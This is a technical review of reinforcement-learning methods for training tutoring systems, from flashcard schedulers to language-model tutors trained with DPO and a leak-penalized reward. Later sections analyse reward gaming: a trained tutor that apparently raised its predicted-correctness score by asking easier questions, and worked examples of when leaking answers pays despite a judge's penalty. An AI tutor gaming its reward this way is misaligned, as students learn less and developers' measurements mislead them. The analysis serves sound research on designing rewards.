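The researchers found two likely causes. The students differed from those in the records, and a later analysis showed that the models predicted a much smaller advantage for children from one school district. The order of the problems may have mattered more. Earlier students had usually reached the quick problems after doing many others, which may be why those problems took them so little time. When the new policy put the same problems at the start, students took much longer over them.

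Every learner model in the matrix drew its times from the same records, so every column contained the same mistake. Adding more models of that kind would have made the researchers more confident without correcting it. Language-model students carry the same risk. Several of them may predict that a tutor works because they were trained on similar text and all process the whole conversation without lapses in attention.

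### Forty-one experiments with real students

The two null results led Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill to look at other groups' results. In 2019 they published a review of 34 papers containing 41 studies that compared a policy learned from student data with another way of ordering instruction. In 21 studies, the learned policy did significantly better than every alternative on some measure, typically a post-test score or the time students needed to master the material. Four more showed a benefit only for low-performing students. Ten found no significant difference, and in one a comparison policy did better. The other five had mixed results.

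The successful studies often reported large effects of at least 0.8 standard deviations. But 71% of the studies that found a benefit, for all students or for the weaker ones, had compared the learned policy only with random order or with other learned policies that had no record of working. That share was 35% among the studies that found no benefit. Part of the success therefore comes from weak comparisons. Random order isn't always a poor choice, though, because with flashcards it happens to space out reviews, which helps memory.

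Success also depended on what the program had to decide. For flashcard tasks such as foreign vocabulary, the learned policy beat the alternatives in 11 of 14 studies. Psychologists have studied memory for over a century, and most of the 14 studies used learner models that include forgetting. The two that found no difference, from 1967 and 2001, both used a learner model without forgetting.

Of ten studies in which the program chose between types of activity, such as a worked example or a problem to solve, four found that the learned policy worked better for all students, and four more found that it worked better for weaker students. When the program had to order topics that build on one another, as in the fractions tutor, no study found a learned policy that outperformed all the policies it was compared with. The student's state then depends on everything they have done so far, and estimating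 a model of that state may take more data than any school can supply.

Results also depended on the setting. Of 15 classroom studies, three found the learned policy significantly better and four found a benefit only for low performers. Students in laboratory studies often met the material for the first time and only through the program, so their prior knowledge varied less. At least 23 further papers compared policies only on simulated students, and the fractions experiments suggest reading those results cautiously.

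*Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, a later paper from 2020, tested a scheduler for online courses with real learners. The scheduler needs neither existing course data nor labels saying which skill each activity teaches. It compared well with two other ways of assigning activities when learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout were considered together. This combined comparison does not show how much of the advantage came from learning gains.

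### A tutor that may have helped the weakest students

*Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023) also reports benefits for low performers. As part of a story, children in grades 3 to 5 worked out the volume and weight of a box of chocolates with help from a chat character. Whenever a child wrote a message, the program chose one of four responses: a direct hint, a gentler guiding prompt, encouragement or a smiley face. Teachers and designers had written the responses beforehand. The program's choice depended on eight numbers, including the child's grade, pre-test score, mathematics anxiety and failed attempts.

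Each child's session earned the reward

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\max(0,\ \text{post}_i-\text{pre}_i)-0.013\,n_{\text{hints}}+0.1\,n_{\text{helpful}}-8\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{quit}]$$

The reward rises with each test question that the child got wrong before the lesson and right after it, and it does not fall when an answer goes from right to wrong. Hints lower the reward, but it takes 77 of them to cancel one improved answer. Ten clicks on the "helpful" button raise it as much as one improved answer does, and quitting lowers it by as much as the whole test can add. The weak penalty on hints did little harm here because the children took the post-test without the guide and with different numbers from the pre-test, so a hint helped their score only if they could use the method again.

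Ruan and colleagues used simulated children only to test the algorithm and choose its settings. In simulation, a couple of hundred children were enough to train a small policy. With real children, the policy was still fluctuating after 28 updates, each based on about ten sessions. The kinds of children recruited changed over time, and one group already scored near the maximum, so they had almost no room to improve.

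The second study tested a fixed policy on children from a broader population. This policy was trained to imitate the average behaviour of the changing policy, a simple way of learning from recorded lessons. In both studies, the control group did the same mathematics without the story or the guide.

| | Children | Average gain, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, control | 68 | 0.44 |
| Study 1, guide | 258 | 0.84 |
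| Study 2, control | 18 | −0.22 |
| Study 2, guide | 17 | 0.70 |

Neither difference was significant. Among children who scored 0 to 2 on the pre-test, those with the guide gained 2.02 points in the first study (41 children) and 2.29 in the second (seven children). Some of that gain would have come without any teaching, since children picked for a low score tend to do better on a second test. Comparing them with low-scoring control children is fairer. That difference was significant only in the second study, and not after Ruan and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

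Even a firm result would not have shown that reinforcement learning was responsible, because no group had the story and a guide that picked its responses at random. Ruan and colleagues argue that the story alone is an unlikely cause, since an earlier study with a story and step-by-step hints found no benefit. They also found that the fixed policy gave direct hints more often to children with high pre-test scores and used more guiding prompts with low scorers who were anxious about mathematics. They attribute this to stronger students needing less of the struggle that goes with learning something new.

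## Learning a teaching policy from recorded lessons

Ruan and colleagues built the fixed policy for their second study from records of lessons with real children. Learning from records requires no simulated student, because every student reply in the log came from a person. It also avoids trying untested teaching on students. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* lists a student's curriculum and medical treatment among the cases where a bad policy can be costly or dangerous. Anyone responsible for such a policy needs to predict how well it will work before using it.

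A limitation of recorded lessons is that they show only what followed the actions the tutor took. If the tutor always explained the first step of a problem, nobody can tell from its records how the same students would have coped with a question instead. Researchers can avoid this problem by letting the tutor choose at random among reasonable actions while collecting the data.

### Asking or telling in a physics tutor

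Chi, VanLehn and colleagues (2011) took this approach with Cordillera, a program that taught college students about work and energy through dialogue. Chi's doctoral dissertation, *Do Micro-Level Tutorial Decisions Matter* (2009), gives the details.

At most steps of a problem, Cordillera could either ask the student for the next idea or state it, choices that Chi calls *elicit* and *tell*. For example, when a student needed the kinetic energy of a rock, the tutor could ask which principle would help or announce that they would apply the definition of kinetic energy. At some steps the tutor also chose whether to have the student justify an answer. All students solved the same seven problems by the same route, so these choices changed how the tutor taught without changing the content. Holding the content equal matters because *An evaluation of pedagogical tutorial tactics for a natural language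 tutoring system* reports that earlier studies that did so had found little evidence that a tutor's decisions affect learning. Hidden human helpers matched each student's reply to the nearest expected answer, which kept errors in language understanding out of the results, but they did not control what the tutor did next.

In 2007, 64 students worked through the problems with a version of Cordillera that made every choice at random, about 305 choices per student. They took the same 33-question test before and after, and their average score rose from 0.48 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

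Chi then used these dialogues to learn policies. The reward came from the *normalized learning gain*, which is the improvement a student made divided by the largest improvement possible:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{post}-\text{pre}}{1-\text{pre}}$$

A student who goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has a gain of 0.5. To help with credit assignment, Chi divided the subject into small pieces of knowledge, such as the definition of kinetic energy, and graded the tests separately for each. The tutor's choices about kinetic energy earned a reward based only on the kinetic energy part of the test. An algorithm passed this final reward back to the earlier choices in the dialogue.

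The first attempt used a crude version of the reward. For each piece of knowledge, the tutor received +100 for a student whose gain was in the upper half and −100 for one in the lower half. A student just above the middle counted as much as one who had learned everything. The 37 new students who worked with the resulting policies in 2008 learned about as much as the students with the random tutor.

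For the next attempt, Chi used the records of both groups and let each policy draw on more information about the dialogue. This time Chi produced two sets of policies. One set favoured the choices that had contributed most to learning, and the other favoured those that had contributed little or nothing. In 2009, Chi assigned 57 students to the two sets at random:

| | High-gain policies | Low-gain policies |
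|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | 28 |
| Average before the lessons | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Average after the lessons | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Average normalized gain | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Share of elicit-or-tell choices that were questions | 76% | 76% |

The difference in normalized gain is almost one standard deviation and is statistically significant. Both tutors asked questions equally often, so the difference cannot come from asking more. They differed in which concepts they asked about. For the definition of work, the high-gain tutor always asked and the low-gain tutor always told. For the change of energy in a system that outside forces act on, the high-gain tutor always told, while the low-gain tutor asked about half the time. Chi could not say what made the high-gain policies better.

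These results are stronger evidence that small choices matter than that a learned policy beats an ordinary one, because the comparison group had a tutor designed to teach badly. When Chi compared all the groups, the high-gain students also did better than the students with the random tutor, but the two groups took part two years apart and with different helpers. The low-gain students did no worse than the random group. In a later dissertation that Chi supervised, *Improving Student Learning Through Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Induced Pedagogical Policies*, Zhou also considers a second level of choice, whether students solve a whole problem themselves or study it as a worked example.

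### How to judge a new policy on old lessons

Chi chose each policy by the reward it would earn in a model fitted to the recorded dialogues. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (2014), Mandel, Liu and colleagues object that this estimate is not statistically consistent, meaning that it may not approach the true value even with unlimited data. They instead use *importance sampling*, which reweights the recorded lessons to resemble those the new policy would have given.

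Take 100 recorded lessons with a single choice in each. The recorded tutor asked a question in half of them and told the student the step in the other half. After a question, 60% of students passed the test, and after telling, 40% did. A new policy would ask 80% of the time. Questions would be 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times as common as in the records, so each lesson with a question counts 1.6 times. Each lesson with telling counts 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. The estimated pass rate for the new policy is

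$$\frac{50\times 0.6\times 1.6+50\times 0.4\times 0.4}{100}=0.56$$

which is also what 80% of 0.6 plus 20% of 0.4 comes to.

The same reasoning works for a whole dialogue. Let $h_t$ be the conversation before the tutor's turn $t$, $a_t$ the tutor's action and $o_t$ the student's reply. If the tutor follows a policy $\pi$, the probability of a dialogue $\tau$ with $T$ turns is

$$P_\pi(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,S(o_t\mid h_t,a_t)$$

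where $S$ is the probability that the student replies in that way. Let $\mu$ be the recorded tutor's policy and $R(\tau)$ the reward for the dialogue. The expected reward of the new policy is

$$V(\pi)=\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,R(\tau)=\sum_\tau P_\mu(\tau)\,\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)}\,R(\tau)$$

The second sum is an average over dialogues with the recorded tutor, each multiplied by a ratio. Nobody knows $S$, but it depends only on the student, so it appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. What remains is the weight of a dialogue, and averaging over $m$ recorded dialogues gives the estimate:

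$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid h_t)},\qquad \hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}w(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i)$$

Importance sampling needs no learner model because $S$ cancels. It does require the probability that the recorded tutor would take each action, and that tutor must have had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. Under these conditions the estimate is unbiased, so it would be right on average if the data collection were repeated many times, but a single estimate can still be far off.

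### What happens over ten turns

The weights multiply from turn to turn. Suppose a dialogue has ten tutor turns, and at each turn the recorded tutor asked a question with probability 0.5 and the new policy would ask one with probability 0.8. If the recorded tutor asked at every turn, the weight is 1.6 after one turn, 10.5 after five and 110 after ten. If it asked at five turns and told at the other five, the final weight is 0.11.

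| Questions in ten turns | Share of recorded dialogues | Weight of each dialogue | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 62.3% | 0.11 or less | 3.3% |
| 6 | 20.5% | 0.43 | 8.8% |
| 7 | 11.7% | 1.72 | 20.1% |
| 8 | 4.4% | 6.87 | 30.2% |
| 9 | 1.0% | 27.5 | 26.8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 110 | 10.7% |

About 55 of 1,000 recorded dialogues contain eight or more questions, and those 55 account for two thirds of the total weight, so the estimate depends mostly on how those few students happened to do. A common rule of thumb is to divide the number of dialogues by the average squared weight, which here is $1.36^{10}\approx 21.6$. By this measure, 1,000 recorded dialogues provide about as much information about the new policy as 46 dialogues conducted with it. If each dialogue has twenty turns instead of ten, they provide only as much as about two.

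A policy closer to the recorded one loses less of the data. If it asks with probability 0.7, the 1,000 ten-turn dialogues are equivalent to about 227 collected with the policy itself. But over 300 choices, roughly the number in a student's work with Cordillera, even this policy would need about $2\times10^{19}$ recorded dialogues to match a single one collected with it.

If some rewards arrive during the lesson, researchers can reduce the noise. A reward at turn 3 cannot depend on what the tutor does at turn 7, so its weight needs only the first three ratios. This doesn't help when the only reward comes from a test at the end. Researchers can also divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $m$, which makes the estimate steadier but biased. Mandel and colleagues reject that option where a wrong decision would have serious consequences.

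### Choosing the next concept in a fractions game

Mandel and colleagues tried importance sampling on Refraction, an online fractions puzzle game in which players split laser beams to send each spaceship the right amount of power. Many players quit early, so the researchers wanted a policy that would order the first concepts, such as splitting into halves or thirds, to keep more of them playing. There were seven concepts and only six choices to make, which kept the weights manageable.

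The log came from an educational website where the game had picked each next concept at random from those allowed. Over about six weeks, 11,300 players reached the first of these choices. The rules allowed 560 orders of concepts, so even if every player had finished, each order would have had only about 20 players on average.

A policy can also score well on a log by fitting patterns peculiar to that log. The players changed over time, for example during school holidays, so the researchers divided the log into five consecutive periods and tested each policy on a period not used to train it. This check affected which learner model they chose. Their models had 5, 10, 15 or 20 hidden states to represent a player's condition. The models with 15 and 20 states predicted players' behaviour better than the one with 10, even on new data, but the policies based on them earned less reward. A model can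 use its capacity to represent details of behaviour that don't affect which concept should come next. Policies tuned directly to maximize the importance-sampling estimate also did badly on the held-out periods, though their simple form may partly explain this.

The reward was one point for each concept a player completed after the first, and the last point also required passing a test level. Players could leave at any time, so the researchers had no practical way to give everyone a final test. They argue that students cannot learn without staying engaged and that completing a concept takes some mastery, but they acknowledge that players can eventually get through most levels by trial and error. The reward therefore measured how long players kept going more than what they had learned about fractions.

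The researchers then tested four policies on 2,000 new players, 500 for each:

- The policy that adapted to the player earned 32% more reward than random order, a difference of 0.38 concepts, or roughly one extra level. The difference was statistically significant.
- The best fixed order did not do significantly better than random order.
- The order that the game's designers had chosen and tested did slightly worse than random order, though not significantly.

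All four averages fell inside the ranges that importance sampling had predicted, but those ranges were wide.

As far as the researchers could tell, the adaptive policy reacted mainly to how a player did in the introduction. Players who did well went on to halves, and players who did poorly went on to a spatial concept that involves no mathematics. That is a sensible way to stop struggling players from quitting, but the reward didn't measure whether they learned more about fractions.

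### Logs of conversations

Language-model tutors are harder to train from logs than the Refraction policy was, because each action is a whole reply rather than one of seven concepts. A new model will almost never write exactly what a recorded tutor wrote. If the recorded tutors were human, researchers also have to estimate the probabilities $\mu$.

Suitable logs are also scarce. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues note that few good tutoring datasets are public. One of these, MathDial, pairs real teachers with simulated students, so it does not record how people learn. In the survey by Adak and colleagues, only 15 of 88 studies optimize the tutor's policy. Some of the training called offline reinforcement learning uses no human students. For example, *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) applies DPO with a simulated student and lists the lack of real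 students as its most significant limitation.

Reward-weighted fine-tuning is one method that avoids multiplying weights. It trains the tutor to imitate recorded replies, giving more weight to those that led to good results. A typical weight is $\exp(\beta A)$, where $A$ is the reply's estimated advantage over what would be expected in that situation. With $\beta=3$, a reply with an advantage of 0.5 has a weight of about 4.5, and a reply with an advantage of −0.5 has a weight of about 0.22. The method is fairly safe because the tutor mostly learns to do what some recorded tutor did, but for the same reason it is unlikely to find a better way to teach that is missing from the log.

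*Learning Adaptive Tutor Policies for Conversational Language Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a Stanford course project by Bora, applies this kind of weighting to teaching moves instead of whole replies. A small network called the director reads the last six turns and picks one of eight moves, such as asking a follow-up question, giving an example or changing the topic. A language model would then turn the move into a sentence. The log came from a commercial language-tutoring product and contains 503 lessons and 10,222 tutor turns. Bora calls the recorded tutors human, although the paper elsewhere describes such logs as human–AI interaction.

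The reward measured engagement through the student's next reply. The tutor earned one point for any reply, plus half a point for each length the reply reached among 5, 15 and 30 words. It lost a quarter of a point for a reply of two words or fewer and a full point for no reply. Bora acknowledges that longer replies don't always mean better learning.

To compare policies without real learners, Bora used *fitted Q evaluation*. This method trains a network to predict the total reward that will follow each move. The target for each prediction is the reward recorded for that turn plus the network's own prediction for the next turn. No weights multiply, but the network has to guess the value of moves that rarely occur in the log. The recorded tutors earned 26.55 points per lesson on average, and the policies received these estimates:

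| Policy | Estimated reward per lesson |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the eight moves | 9.94 |
| Plain imitation of the recorded tutors | 24.30 |
| Weighted imitation | 24.72 |
| A follow-up question at every turn | 26.17 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 41.97 |

Bora concludes that conservative Q-learning's apparent 58% lead over the recorded tutors is an evaluation error, even though the method deliberately lowers its estimates for moves that are rare in the data. The learned policy changed only about 11% of the tutors' choices, and its estimate rose from 22 to 42 as Bora made it choose its favourite move more consistently. The rise is weak evidence alone, since a policy that really was better would also lose value when its choices became more random. A more useful check is the rule of always asking a follow-up question, which is perfectly consistent too, but whose estimate stayed close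 to the recorded tutors' result. Follow-up questions make up 73% of the log, so the network had plenty of data on them. The inflated estimates therefore seem to come from consistently choosing moves that the log covers poorly.

The paper also reports that students' replies to examples averaged 9 words, compared with 18 for follow-up questions. The policy mostly replaced follow-up questions with examples, so it is unlikely to have raised a reward based on reply length by more than half.

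The policies with believable estimates did no better than the one-move rule. The log may have had too little variety for them to learn more. Only 22 of the 10,222 tutor turns corrected an error and 58 cleared up confusion, and Bora assigned even those labels by searching for keywords. A director trained on this log has almost no information about when to correct a student's mistake. Bora proposes to test the director on simulated students played by language models.

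## A tutor rewarded for the student's next correct answer

A log of lessons cannot show how a student would have answered a question the tutor never asked. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (March 2025), Scarlatos, Liu and colleagues therefore use a model to predict whether the student's next reply will be correct. The predictions let them compare several messages a tutor could send at the same point in a conversation. They then train a small language model to write messages like the better ones.

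The conversations come from *MathDial* (2023), for which Macina, Daheim and colleagues recruited 91 people with teaching experience and had models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family play the students. For each word problem, they had a model write 50 solutions and picked the most common wrong answer. A model instructed to hold the misunderstanding behind that answer then chatted with a teacher, who tried to lead it to the right one. The teachers rated most of the mistakes and most of the simulated students' behaviour as plausible for a sixth grader.

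### Scoring the candidate messages

Scarlatos and colleagues collect four candidate messages for each tutor turn in a recorded conversation. One is the message the human tutor sent. GPT-4o, a large OpenAI model, writes another from a prompt that includes the scoring criteria. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion, write the other two from a generic prompt to act as a mathematics tutor. The candidates' uneven quality is useful because DPO learns from poor messages as well as good ones.

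The predictor, LLMKT, is itself a version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024), in *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, trained further for this task. It reads the conversation up to and including the tutor's new message, along with a list of the $K$ skills that the tutor's question requires. For each skill, the program compares the probabilities that the model gives to "True" and "False" as its next word, and so gets an estimate $z_k$ of the chance that the student has mastered the skill. The average is the predicted chance of a correct reply:

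$$y=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z_k$$

On new MathDial conversations, LLMKT has an AUC of about 0.76. Given one correct student reply and one wrong one, it assigns the correct reply the higher probability about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Scarlatos and colleagues call the model highly accurate, which is generous. Its correct-or-wrong predictions are right 68% of the time, while always predicting the more common outcome would be right 53% of the time. The task is hard for other methods too. *Exploring LLMs for Predicting Tutor Strategy and Student Outcomes in Dialogues* (Ikram, Scarlatos and Lan, 2025) reports 52% to 54% accuracy on MathDial for methods given only the sequence of teaching moves, and 64% for a small Llama model given the text.

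GPT-4o supplies the other score. It checks six yes-or-no items: whether the message is accurate, helps the student move forward, pinpoints the mistake, offers a useful hint, withholds the final answer and encourages the student. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. Only the overall score, rescaled to a number $r$ between 0 and 1, counts towards the training signal:

$$s=\lambda y+(1-\lambda)r$$

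The parameter $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two scores and defaults to 0.5. If one candidate's $s$ exceeds another's by more than 0.1, the program makes the two a training pair and marks the higher one as better. It forms no pair when the gap is smaller, because the difference is too likely to be noise.

One test conversation shows how the rule works. Chloe buys strawberries at \$50 a dozen and sells them at \$30 for half a dozen, and the student has to find her profit on 50 dozen. The student has worked out that she takes in \$60 per dozen but calls all of it profit. The last column of the table assumes $r$ is the rubric score divided by ten.

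| Author of the message | What the message does | $y$ | Rubric | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutor | Reminds the student that the strawberries cost money and says to try again | 0.33 | 4 | 0.365 |
| GPT-4o | Works out a profit of \$5 per half dozen and asks for the total | 0.59 | 10 | 0.795 |
| Trained tutor | Asks for the cost of half a dozen, as \$50 divided by 2 | 0.84 | 10 | 0.920 |

GPT-4o's message scores 0.43 higher than the human tutor's, so the two would form a pair in training. The trained tutor's message scores 0.125 higher than GPT-4o's, which is also enough to form a pair. These last two messages both have a perfect rubric score, so the 0.125 gap comes entirely from LLMKT's score, and it would not exceed the threshold if $\lambda$ were 0.4 or less.

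### What the training changed

The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate about 3,000 of GPT-4o's messages. They then applied DPO to 9,662 pairs. For a conversation $x$ with a better message $t^w$ and a worse one $t^l$, DPO minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(t^w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t^w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(t^l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(t^l\mid x)}\right)$$

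where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model after the imitation stage and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better message gains probability relative to the worse one, and it levels off once the bracket is large. A small $\beta$ postpones that point. For the bracket to reach 2, the better message has to gain on the worse one by a factor of about 55 if $\beta$ is 0.5, and by a factor of nearly 500 million if $\beta$ is 0.1. Spread over a message of several dozen words, even the larger factor is a modest change per word. Scarlatos and colleagues chose 0.1, because the tutor had to move well away from its starting point before LLMKT's predictions improved.

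The table gives averages over 3,101 tutor turns from 588 test conversations.

| Source of the messages | Predicted chance of a correct reply | Rubric score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 0.45 | 6.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 9.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted with the criteria | 0.43 | 7.20 |
| The same, trained to imitate the human tutors | 0.47 | 4.73 |
| The same, trained to imitate GPT-4o | 0.47 | 8.93 |
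| The same, after DPO | 0.65 | 9.37 |

Compared with imitating GPT-4o, DPO raised the prediction by 0.18 and the rubric score slightly. The human tutors' low rubric score mostly reflects their style. Their messages were almost always accurate, but many were short and just told the student to try again. Nobody had asked the tutors to follow this rubric.

The researchers also trained tutors with $\lambda$ at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and compared them on 500 turns. As $\lambda$ increased, predicted correctness generally rose and the rubric score fell. But predicted correctness did not rise between 0.75 and 1, and the rubric score was lower at 0 than at 0.25. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that a little of each signal helps the tutor do better on the other. The threshold may also contribute, because when only the rubric counts, messages with tied scores form no pairs and the tutor has fewer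 comparisons to learn from.

Two volunteer university students then ranked messages from the human tutors, GPT-4o and the trained tutor by how likely each was to lead to a correct reply. They did this at 50 points in ten conversations, without knowing who had written which message. The trained tutor had the best average rank, 1.75, against 2.12 for the human tutors and 2.13 for GPT-4o. It also had the best rubric score, 8.55 against 8.07 for GPT-4o and 7.36 for the human tutors. Its leads were statistically significant.

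However, the two volunteers hardly agreed with each other. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.06 between the volunteers and averaged 0.08 between them and LLMKT. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.06 means the volunteers put two messages in the same order about 53% of the time. Many weak preferences can still produce a real difference in the averages, but the rankings give almost no support to LLMKT's individual predictions.

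The trained tutor raised those predictions mainly by asking for something concrete that the student could probably manage. It asked questions more often than other tutors, which often told the student to redo the calculation. For example, it asked one student how long a 200 GB download takes at 2 GB per minute. The training data did not specify this strategy as a goal. Like GPT-4o, the tutor handled partly correct answers badly, sometimes ignoring the student's progress and pursuing an error that no longer mattered.

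### Raising the score with an easier question

Splitting a problem into manageable steps is good teaching, but it can also remove the part the student needs to learn. The strawberry student's mistake was to leave out the cost. The trained tutor's message gives the next step and names the operation, so the student only has to divide 50 by 2. The answer "25" would show that the student can divide, but it would reveal very little about whether the student understands why the cost matters.

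Item response theory, the standard mathematics of test design, separates a student's ability $a$ from a question's difficulty $d$:

$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}$$

When the student's ability and the question's difficulty are both 0, the student has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Lowering the difficulty to −1.7 raises the chance to about 85%, and so does raising the ability to 1.7. A tutor can make the question easier in one message, while teaching the student that much usually takes far longer. If the tutor is rewarded for the next correct answer, both changes raise its expected reward equally.

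LLMKT's predictions do depend on question difficulty. In one conversation that Scarlatos, Baker and Lan examined, LLMKT predicted a 53% chance that a real student would answer the first question correctly. The student did, but LLMKT predicted only a 33% chance for the next question, which was harder, and the student got it wrong. Taking difficulty into account makes the predictions more accurate, but it also makes it easier for a tutor to raise its reward by asking easier questions. *A Unified Response Framework for Questions and Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes a way to use tutoring dialogues to estimate difficulty and ability separately. With such a model, a developer could reward only the rise in ability.

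In the 2025 study, the rubric is the main protection against questions that are too easy, and it rules out the crudest ones. Asking the strawberry student for 2 + 2 would fail the item on moving forward, and stating the total profit would fail the item on withholding. But no item measures how much work the question leaves to the student. GPT-4o's strawberry message scored 10 even though, as Scarlatos and colleagues point out, it gives away half of the solution.

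A tutor could also lose some rubric points without lowering its total reward. At $\lambda=0.5$, a rise of 0.1 in predicted correctness makes up for one point on the rubric, so a question that raises the prediction from 0.50 to 0.85 could lose 3.5 points and still earn the same reward. On average, the trained tutor did not have to make this trade, since it kept a rubric score of 9.37 while asking easier questions. The researchers report that its questions usually required more than simple arithmetic, but they base this on reading examples and give no count.

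### One predictor for training and testing

The rise from 0.47 to 0.65 is a rise in LLMKT's predictions, which were also used to choose the training pairs. Suppose LLMKT overrates every message ending in a short sum by 0.1. DPO would teach the tutor to write such messages, and they would score 0.1 too high on the test. Testing on new conversations wouldn't help, because LLMKT would make the same error there. The fractions researchers had a similar problem when they simulated students with the learner model that had produced the policy. Grading with a different predictor would have been a better check, and testing with students who replied would have been better still. LLMKT doesn't write replies, so no student, human or simulated, answered the trained tutor.

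The skill lists may add another error. Scarlatos and colleagues took them from annotations of the recorded conversations, so LLMKT apparently scored each new message on the skills that the human tutor's original question required, even if the new message asked about something else.

Almost every other step relies on GPT-4o's judgement. It marked the student replies used to train LLMKT, wrote the messages that the tutor first imitated, and applied the rubric in both training and testing. Three former mathematics teachers accepted 93% of its correctness labels in a sample of real tutoring conversations. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may favour its own style when judging messages, which could explain why volunteers rated the trained tutor above GPT-4o although the tutor did not score higher on the automatic rubric.

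Even a perfect LLMKT would have predicted the replies of GPT-3.5 acting as a confused child. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) later found in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* that language models prompted this way imitate real students poorly. Scarlatos, Baker and Lan had also trained and tested LLMKT on 153 conversations between human students and Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. It reached an AUC of 0.66 and an accuracy of 58%, the same accuracy as always predicting the more common outcome. The set was small and many conversations stopped early, so more data might improve the result.

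### Looking one reply ahead

A question can be worth asking even if the student answers it wrongly. The tutor could ask the strawberry student, "Where does the \$50 that Chloe paid come into your calculation?" Suppose the student has a 50% chance of answering this well and a 90% chance of dividing 50 by 2 correctly. Suppose the student then has a 60% chance of solving a similar problem alone after the harder question, but only a 40% chance after the division. A reward for the next correct answer favours the division. It also gives no credit for a wrong answer that exposes the misunderstanding, which the tutor could then address.

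Macina and colleagues criticize the method on these grounds. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, the tutor that does best on a single turn may just give answers away. Records of whole conversations don't settle which tutoring moves help students learn. In MathDial, Ikram and colleagues found that telling the student a step or an answer was associated with less success by the end, but teachers tended to do this when the student was already stuck. On a forum for real algebra students, instructions and explanations were associated with more success.

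Scarlatos and colleagues tested their tutor one message at a time, in conversations that human tutors had led up to that point, so the results don't show whether it could guide a student to the end of a problem. Rewarding the number of correct answers over a whole conversation would not fix the objective, because a tutor could raise the count by asking many easy questions. Rewarding the student's success after the conversation, as Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues do, removes that incentive, but a tutor can then get the reward by leaking the answer.

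## A tutor rewarded when the student solves the same problem, with a penalty for leaking the answer

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues at ETH Zurich reward the tutor with the student's post-test score, minus a penalty if a judging model rejects the dialogue. The score is the share of the student's eight attempts at the tutored problem that succeed. The student can still see the conversation during these attempts, so the tutor could raise the score by giving away the answer, which the penalty discourages. The group presented the work in November 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. The system was later called TutorRL after *TutorRL-7B*, a trained tutor the group released on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the account eth-nlped.

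### The penalty

The reward for a whole dialogue is

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}}-1)\,\lambda$$

where $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of correct attempts, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if the judge accepts the dialogue and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. (In the previous section $\lambda$ balanced two scores; here it is a deduction.) An accepted dialogue earns $r_{\text{sol}}$, and a rejected one earns $r_{\text{sol}}-\lambda$. Each correct attempt adds 0.125, so at $\lambda=0.75$ a rejection costs as much as six failed attempts.

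During training, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judges the dialogue using two prompts. With the first, it checks whether the tutor revealed too much too early. With the second, it rejects overlong messages, a tutor who does most of the talking, unnatural exchanges and switches out of English. The program runs each prompt twice, and a single rejection among the four verdicts triggers the penalty. The penalty is therefore the same for a stray Spanish phrase as for announcing the answer. Neither prompt tells the judge to check the tutor's mathematics, so a false statement lowers the reward only if it makes the student fail.

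The researchers also tried a "hard" version, in which every rejected dialogue earns $-\lambda$ however well the student does afterwards.

### When leaking pays

Suppose the student succeeds with probability $q_G$ after a dialogue in which the tutor guides, and with probability $q_T$ after one in which the tutor tells. Suppose also that the judge never rejects guiding and rejects telling with probability $p$. On average, guiding earns $q_G$ and telling earns $q_T-\lambda p$, so telling earns more whenever

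$$q_T-q_G>\lambda p$$

Leaking increases the tutor's expected reward if it raises the solve rate by more than the penalty times the chance of getting caught. In the hard version, a caught leak also loses the reward for the solve rate, so the condition becomes $q_T-q_G>p\,(q_T+\lambda)$, which is harder to meet.

The numbers in the next table are invented. The student succeeds 50% of the time after guidance and 90% of the time after being told the answer, and the judge catches half of the leaks.

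| Average reward | Guiding | Telling, λ = 0.5 | Telling, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Hard version | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.05 |

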